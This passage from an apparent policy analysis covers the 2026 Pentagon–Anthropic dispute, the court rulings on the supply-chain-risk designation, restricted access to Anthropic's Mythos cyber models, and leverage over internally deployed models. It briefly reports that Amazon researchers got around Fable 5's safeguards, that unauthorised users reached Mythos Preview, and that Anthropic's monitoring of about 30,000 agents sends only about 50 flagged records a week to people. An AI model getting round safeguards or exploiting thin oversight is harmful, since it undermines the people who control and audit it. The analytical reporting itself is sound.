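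The Pentagon held that the military should decide how to use its tools, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reports. If so, Anthropic's limits would have constrained the military little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who should decide.

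Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that the military call the company in real time to request exceptions. A commander could reasonably object to that. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael complained more broadly in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The terms he described go well beyond the two restrictions in the court record.

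### Ending the contracts

On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth's mildest possible threat was to stop buying from Anthropic, as any customer can. But the $200 million at stake is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue at its average pace in the first nine months of 2026, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

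Losing Claude did not look very harmful to the Pentagon either. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, although Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

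Anthropic was in much the same position as a news agency that refuses to sell while its competitors keep selling. The military would lose only the difference in value between Claude and the next best model.

Anthropic publicly rejected the terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began dropping the technology within days.

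### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act gives the president two main powers over suppliers. He can issue priority orders, which a company must accept and fill before those of other customers, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime, although the maximum penalty is only a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

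An order to deliver the existing military version of Claude before serving other customers would be an ordinary use of the Act. The government's power to make Anthropic drop its conditions is much less clear. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could answer that Anthropic had already negotiated special terms for the military, so those were not its regular terms. It could also cite the Act, which lets the president set conditions when allocating goods and services.

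Making Anthropic change the model would be harder still. Even if the two clauses were removed from the contract, Claude might still refuse some requests because of its training. The regulations let a company reject orders for things it does not supply, and Anthropic could say that a retrained Claude is a different product. In 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold, but the company was already preparing to build them with a specialist firm. Anthropic might also argue that forcing it to train a model to give certain answers violates its freedom of speech.

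No court has settled these questions for AI models, and Anthropic's case will not settle them either. Lawfare reports that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by 27 February. It instead declared Anthropic a danger to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the claim three days earlier that the military might need Claude badly enough to force Anthropic to supply it.

### Declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk

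Shortly after Trump's announcement on 27 February, Hegseth wrote on X that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". He added that, effective immediately, no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Taken literally, this boycott could have crippled the company. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and also have military cloud contracts, so they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The government later conceded that no law authorised the boycott. The designation itself, which Hegseth formally issued on 3 March under two laws, was narrower. It excluded Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on those systems.

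Michael set out the justification in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and called the company's attitude hostile. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

The threat to Anthropic's other business was far larger than the loss of its military contract. More than a hundred corporate customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The estimate comes from Anthropic's own court evidence, but the government did not rebut it.

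### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. It sued in California on 9 March over the measures Trump and Hegseth had announced and over the designation under section 3252, a military procurement law. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures and the designation on 26 March with a preliminary injunction. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch suppliers by lawful means.

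On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

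The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Federal court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (2–1) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have bad intentions? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
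| The Pentagon's procedural errors | Serious | Harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

#### Lin's ruling

The government argued in California that courts should defer to the military on national security, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and said instead that the danger was that the company might secretly "poison" a future version.

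Lin found no evidence for this fear. The Pentagon tests every new model and decides when to install it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. She ruled that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps, such as explaining to Congress which milder measures it had considered. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

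The judge also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing before acting. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, objects that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

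#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law is broader and covers a supplier whose product might fail the military for any reason. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit what the military can do with it, even if the company never touches the model again. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

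The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California record makes similar evidence look weak. The refusals it describes happened while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned one military use of Claude, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to it.

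Still, the majority was right that a developer's training choices affect what its model refuses to do, and a refusal during combat could get people killed. That risk is a good reason for the government to buy from someone else, and perhaps to keep contractors from building Claude into weapons. But the same risk applies to every developer, and the government did not exclude the others.

The two courts disagree about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit's view fits the meeting of 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement, when Hegseth tied the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. Lin's view better fits what came afterwards. Hegseth denounced the company's "arrogance" and announced a boycott far wider than any risk to military software could explain, and Michael complained in his memo about Anthropic's behaviour in the press. The refusal probably started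 the dispute, and the publicity made the punishment harsher.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, while Lin's ruling protects most of Anthropic's other business with the government.

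### The agencies that wanted Claude anyway

The government kept using Anthropic's models while it called them a risk. The Pentagon used them to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected users. The National Security Agency is part of the department that had designated the company a risk. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on Mythos.

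Lin's injunction had already lifted Trump's ban by then, so civilian agencies were free to do this. But their interest shows why a ban is an awkward way to put pressure on a developer whose models the government wants. The better the models are, the more the government loses by banning them. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply-chain work. The Pentagon had shown that it could do without Anthropic for those purposes, but it had not shown that it could make Anthropic comply.

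### If the government had asked for something else

The Pentagon wanted freedom to use Claude in war, not a share of its benefits for the public. A government that demanded cheap AI for hospitals would find the same tools harder to use. The Defense Production Act covers emergencies as well as war, so a president could plausibly use it to obtain AI services in a pandemic, but routine health care would be much harder to present as national defence. The government would also have to pay for what it ordered, so the Act could provide access to AI but not a public share of the developer's profits.

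The supply-chain laws fit such a demand even less well. Refusing hospitals a discount does not make a developer's military software less reliable, and judges would have little reason to defer to the Pentagon about it. The D.C. Circuit refused to intervene in April partly because a war was under way.

Attaching conditions to new contracts looks more promising. For instance, the government could agree to buy a developer's services only if the developer offered public hospitals the same price. Companies that want the business would have a reason to accept, as OpenAI did when it made its deal with the Pentagon. No one can say how much of OpenAI's willingness came from the contract and how much from watching what was happening to Anthropic.

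## Who was allowed to use Anthropic's Mythos models

Governments argued over who could use Anthropic's Mythos models at all, whereas the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted looser terms. Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to about 50 organisations in April 2026. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until September, partly because the US government ordered Anthropic in June to deny foreigners access to its newest models.

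### Why Anthropic limited the first model

Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let attackers break in. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree on* reports that Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. Attackers could use the same ability, so Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to fix its flaws before anyone else had a comparable model.

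On 7 April Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to members of its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven American launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover their use of the model. The only known user outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had evaluated the model before its release, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos, modelul AI atât de puternic încât*.

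Organisations outside the programme still gained something, because a hospital in Lisbon gets the same Windows updates as one in Chicago. But Glasswing partners had little reason to check software that only Portuguese hospitals use. A published fix can also show attackers where the old flaw was, endangering anyone slow to install it.

Some experts doubted that the model was as special as Anthropic claimed. The security researcher Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", though he also thought people were right to be alarmed. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Fort's test suggests that organisations without Mythos were not helpless, but it does not show that the smaller models could replace Mythos, because detecting a flaw that somebody has already described is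 easier than discovering it.

### From 50 organisations to 200

In late April, Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organisations access, for a total of 120. According to The Next Web, a Trump administration official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed the plan. The White House was worried about misuse. It also thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the service for federal agencies such as the National Security Agency.

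This objection seems only to have delayed the expansion. After several weeks of work with the government and existing partners, Anthropic announced on 2 June that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* gives the Financial Times' list of countries, which includes Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and much of western Europe. India is the only country on the list that the World Bank does not class as high-income.

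Anthropic's way of choosing partners helps explain this. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Kenya's power company would struggle to meet that standard, because fewer than 60 million people live in Kenya. The standard makes sense if the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible with a limited number of places, but it leaves out almost every institution that serves a single small or medium-sized country.

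Some American agencies also had to wait. CISA, which defends US government networks and critical infrastructure, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

### Europe's invitation and the American order

European Commission officials negotiated with Anthropic for weeks and visited San Francisco in late May. On 1 June a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the talks and welcomed the prospect of access, as Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports. Anthropic had invited ENISA to join Glasswing, whose members may use Mythos only for defence. ENISA said the terms were still open. According to Mediafax, one unsettled term was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while ENISA used the model. A public agency has good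 reason to worry about this, so Anthropic probably did not cause all of the delay.

On 9 June, before they had agreed, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked dangerous requests. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

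Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. American export controls can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that this could also apply when a company's internal software automatically sends foreign employees' requests to a controlled model.

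The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It was reportedly also worried that China might gain access to Mythos 5 (RANE, 2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern. It later reported that many weaker models could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's tests. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic wanted its product back and was judging its own safeguards, but if its tests were sound, the order withheld very little that attackers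 could not get from other models.

ENISA then learned that it would not get access after all. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, confirmed they still had access to Mythos Preview. It was unclear how Anthropic decided who could keep it.

The order alone doesn't explain ENISA's exclusion. Anthropic said the order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which case it did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from ENISA. Perhaps Anthropic had meant to give ENISA the newer model, or did not want to add a new foreign user just after the government had objected to them.

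### What the US government got in return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Two days earlier, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) had reported that some government intelligence staff had lost access to the model. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when its foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

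In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company describes what it did to end the dispute. It trained a new safety filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. It also promised the US government:

- earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards before release
- technical staff to work alongside government testers
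- prompt warnings about serious misuse and ways around the safeguards
- a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Some of these promises extended nearly two-year-old cooperation, and Anthropic might have made them anyway. Still, the government gained better access to models, help from the company's experts and a share of its computing power after an 18-day dispute. No other outside party obtained so much from Anthropic so quickly. The government could switch off the company's best product worldwide, and Anthropic could not avoid the order by moving its sales elsewhere.

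### How foreign users got access

In August, Anthropic found a way to share some of Mythos's benefits without letting people use the model directly. A customer can have Mythos 5 scan its software and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this is much safer because an attacker has little chance to steer the model. At first, only companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could use the scans, and only on software they owned.

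On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, five months after the first American companies got Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and the Commission said ENISA would not get that version. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get it either (*Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, Business Standard, 2026).

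Anthropic made Mythos much more widely available in October, when it extended its Cyber Verification Program to the models. Security teams now apply for one of three levels of access. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Main permitted uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
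| Red Team | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations | None |

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized access together with the US government, so the government still has some influence over who gets the most powerful tools. The other two levels do not require US government review. Government teams can apply, and the programme includes Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. ENISA could therefore presumably apply for the current model, but neither the Commission nor Anthropic appears to have said whether it has.

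There is little evidence about access in poorer countries. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Data Ingenious, a software company in Jaipur, India, said on 21 November that it had gained access to Mythos 5.2. Glasswing had no Indian members at first, and the industry association Nasscom reportedly wrote to Anthropic to argue that Indian companies maintain software used around the world. No government of a low-income country appears to have announced that it has a Mythos model.

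Price has become less of an obstacle. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, and charges $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. A large software review that used 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would have cost $3,750 with Mythos Preview and costs $1,200 with Mythos 5.2.

A health ministry in Nairobi could probably afford that, but it would also need engineers to check the results and repair the software. Some participants in the pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed, and it advises organisations to set aside more staff for this work. For a ministry without such staff, a long list of unrepaired flaws would mainly be a security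 risk, because attackers could steal it.

### Caution, computing power and the veto

Organisations could not use Mythos for three different reasons, and a remedy for one would not have solved the others.

Before 12 June, Anthropic's own caution probably kept out the most people. On 2 June, it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. The October programme addresses this by checking applicants' identity, work and security. Cautious developers could have started checking foreign agencies earlier.

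A shortage of computing power may have mattered in April, but the evidence comes from an anonymous official who wanted to keep the list short. It cannot have been the main obstacle by June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so if Anthropic could serve Fable to millions of people, it could have served Mythos to one European agency. When computing power is scarce, someone has to decide who gets it first, and the White House wanted federal agencies to have priority.

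The American veto was different because vetting and extra computing power could not overcome it. It was formally in force for less than three weeks, but foreign access to Mythos remained uncertain for much longer. Other developers have learned that a release abroad can end within hours. They may now ask Washington before offering a powerful model to a foreign government, and outsiders would never hear about the offers that Washington discouraged.

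### What the EU could do

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine in 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026, and Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would allow a fine of about $1 billion.

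These powers are designed to keep dangerous models off the market or make them safer. They do not appear to give the EU a right to obtain a model that a developer prefers not to sell there. If the Commission had ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from Europe, European companies would have lost a useful product and ENISA would still not have had Mythos.

Article 92 of the Act comes closest to a right of access. It lets the Commission request access to a model, through an API or other technical means, to check whether the developer is following the rules or to investigate serious risks. A developer that refuses can be fined. This could have given the EU part of what it wanted, since Regnier had said that access mattered for understanding the risks. It is unclear whether Article 92 would also let ENISA use the model to search European hospitals' software for flaws.

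The Commission would also have to show that the model was on the EU market. That would have been difficult in April, when Mythos Preview had no known users in the EU. It became easier once Anthropic sold Fable 5 there. The Commission could then argue that the underlying model was on the market even if Mythos was not, though no court has decided this.

None of this would have helped while the American order was in force. Anyone who wilfully breaks US export controls can face up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic's managers would have accepted an EU fine rather than hand Mythos 5 to ENISA. The EU's dispute at that point was with the US government. The Netherlands could in theory have threatened to restrict exports by ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But European leaders were very unlikely to risk a trade war with the United States over one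 agency's access to a security tool.

Negotiation worked better, though it was slow. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for ENISA's access. The Commission's new enforcement powers had taken effect less than six weeks earlier and may have made Anthropic more accommodating, but there is no public evidence that the Commission threatened to use them. Anthropic also had less to protect by September because it had already released a better model.

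### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI initially let many more people use its security models than Anthropic did. On 23 April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of vetted defenders, when about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, the OpenAI model was worse at finding flaws.

OpenAI became stricter when its own models improved. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk under its safety rules. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the version it began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it would widen access over time. Astra is divided much like Fable and Mythos, with a safer version for the public and a more powerful one for selected users. The difference between the companies in April probably had more to do with their models'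 capabilities than their views on sharing.

BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing both Astra and Mythos 5 by September, although it is unclear whether the tests included the restricted features. Having a second supplier should make it harder for either company to refuse ENISA or dictate terms, but it would not protect ENISA from another American export order, which could cover both companies.

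### Was it right to keep others out?

The argument for limiting access to a few users is that each new user gives attackers another way to get the model. The Next Web reports that a small group of unauthorised people from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of letting an intruder use the model, and these chances are independent. The chance of at least one intrusion in a year is then about 22 per cent with 50 organisations, 45 per cent with 120 and 63 per cent with 200. The 0.5 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows why the White House could reasonably worry about adding 70 organisations even if each was careful.

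The same calculation makes ENISA's exclusion look unreasonable. Adding one more organisation to a list of 200 raises the risk by only about 0.2 percentage points, and ENISA helps to protect 27 countries. A security agency of allied governments is also less likely to leak than some of the private companies on the list, and Britain's institute had already used the model without any reported problem. Unless the US government had undisclosed information about ENISA, nationality seems to have mattered more than risk.

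The delay mattered because defenders with Mythos had only a temporary head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. On that estimate, defenders who had Mythos from April would have 8 to 14 months to prepare, but ENISA missed the first five.

People abroad had some protection in the meantime. In roughly their first two months, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated serious or critical, many presumably in products Europeans also use. Software written for one country's tax office or railway probably got much less attention. Most of its maintainers had to rely on weaker models at least until August, when Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 scans to Enterprise customers.

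## Models that a company uses only internally

ENISA could at least ask for Mythos, because Anthropic had announced the model and was already giving it to others. A developer could instead keep its best model for its own research, products or investments, which researchers call internal deployment. Most released models go through this stage before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared.

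Outsiders are in the weakest position if the developer never releases the model. No leading developer appears to work this way. The start-up Safe Superintelligence comes closest, since its founders announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Stix and colleagues infer that the company will very probably keep every model it builds before then internal.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have revealed

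On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, so they do not solve 722 separate problems (Exame, *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada*, 2026). Anyone can read the results and build on them, but outsiders could not give the model their own problems.

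A week earlier, an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study had called on developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that scientists cannot use. The group also asked for documentation, proofs that a computer can check, and funding to help mathematicians understand the results. OpenAI met most of these smaller requests but not the main one. It released computer-checkable versions of many proofs and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and promised to fund workshops. It did not publish its prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

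The mathematicians had some leverage, because OpenAI needs them to check and accept its results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after publication, and that it also revised 14 others. But this leverage was not enough to get the mathematicians the model. OpenAI may still release it. The company says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it is working to do so responsibly, and nothing about the episode shows that it intends to keep the model to itself.

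Anthropic sells Claude to the public and also uses it to build the next version. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* defines this as completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did at least large parts of the task in more than 90 per cent of the work, and humans had some involvement in all of it.

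These figures measure how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the research goes. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the researchers' time and now take none, while everything else takes as long as before. Research would then go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the other tasks, or lower, because people have to supervise it. The measurement is also uncertain because Anthropic used AI to rate the work, a weakness that Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions.

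Outside evaluators have looked more closely, but they cannot publish everything they saw. The research group METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and a company determined to hide its progress would probably not have invited METR in.

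### Why outsiders lose their leverage

A developer in California could make $10 billion a year by trading shares with a secret model and sell nothing. France could not charge it a digital services tax, because it would have no French users. A token tax would not work either, since the developer would not bill anyone for tokens. Banning it from the French market would cost it nothing. Under the test from the opening section, France's determination to impose the penalty would make no difference, because the size of the penalty would be zero.

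A model used only internally has no customers who could pressure its developer by stopping their purchases, as the Pentagon could with Claude. Competition law also offers little help, because a company that sells no AI services can hardly dominate the market for them.

Outsiders also need to know that a model exists before they can demand a share of its benefits. Users, researchers and competitors quickly find out what a product can do, but they cannot test a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe the resulting problem for regulators, who may need information about a model to establish their authority over it, but may need that authority to get the information.

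How much leverage remains depends on what the developer does with the model.

| Use of the model | What outsiders would see | What a foreign government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Building the next model | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Trading shares | Some of the trades | Tax or restrict trading on its own exchanges |
| Developing medicines | Patents, clinical trials and the medicine | Refuse approval, negotiate the price or license the patent |

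Medicines give outsiders the most leverage because a developer cannot produce them alone. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) notes that turning a promising molecule into a drug can take a decade, and cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market. The developer would need patients, hospitals and regulators, and would then have to sell the drug in countries that can license the patent without the developer's consent, as Brazil did with efavirenz. Those countries might get a cheaper drug, but not the model that designed it. Outsiders have less leverage in mathematics, where a developer can check many of the results by computer.

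The developer's earlier agreements would be more likely to keep working. A Windfall Clause counts profits from any source, and a public fund's shares would gain value if the company traded well. But a developer that spent all its income on more research might report no profit and pay no dividends for years.

### What the developer still needs

Developing leading models is expensive, and a company without customers has to find the money elsewhere. Anthropic's operating costs in the first nine months of 2026 were about $34.5 billion. If it stopped selling Claude and kept spending at that rate, the $117 billion it expected from its share sales would last about two and a half years. It would save the cost of serving customers, but its commitments of roughly $900 billion imply much higher spending. Investors would have to believe that using the model internally would eventually earn more than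 selling it.

Stix and colleagues think a company might keep its best models for internal use. A company with hundreds of AI researchers could use its models to do the work of tens of millions, and that research could be worth far more than the income from subscriptions. This is speculation for now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

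The developer also needs chips and electricity. Cloud companies and utilities can see how much of their capacity it uses, even if they do not know why, and they can refuse to supply more. They have less leverage if the developer already has a large supply. A company that owned its data centres and improved its models mainly through better software could make a lot of progress without asking suppliers for more.

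Employees can resign or tell outsiders what they have seen. Their leverage will probably shrink as AI does more of the work, because the company will need fewer of them and each will see less of what happens. In August, Anthropic's main internal platform had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time. A monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and people examined only about 50.

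The home state keeps most of its power. In the trading example, the United States could collect 21 per cent of the profit, or $2.1 billion, while France would get nothing. The American government could also use export controls to stop foreign employees from using the model, or try to order the company to provide services for national defence. If the company's shares were listed in New York, it would have to publish accounts that showed the trading profits, though not how the model earned them. People in other countries would depend on the American government to share what it obtained.

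### How long an advantage could last

A company gains little by keeping a model to itself if a competitor soon sells one that is just as good. The leading companies' models are close in performance. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

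Open models are a stronger check because their developers cannot withdraw them. The best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 per cent in March, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. If this is the difference between their Arena ratings, it is about 48 points, and people would prefer the closed model's answer about 57 per cent of the time. That lead is small in everyday use, but it could be large in difficult work such as finding software flaws, which most people on Arena never ask for.

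A difference in scores also doesn't measure how many months the open models need to catch up. For a rough idea, Anthropic forecast that the first users of Mythos would have a head start of 8 to 14 months. If a developer had used such a model secretly for six months before offering it to anyone, it would have been ahead of most competitors for 14 to 20 months. Keeping the model secret permanently might extend the lead further, because competitors could not study it or train their own models on its answers.

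Secrets do leak, however, and a rumour can be enough to make a competitor start work on the same problem. In September OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They made a breakthrough on 15 August. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two major problems. It set its model to work and had a solution about 88 hours after launching its first agents.

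OpenAI's model was evidently much faster, but experts with commercially available tools had been making progress on similar questions. The comparison is harder to interpret if OpenAI trained the model on the drafts that Buckmaster and Alpöge had entered into Codex. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had, and that it did not answer. OpenAI did tell him that the model had not looked up user data.

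#### Why AI research could lengthen the lead

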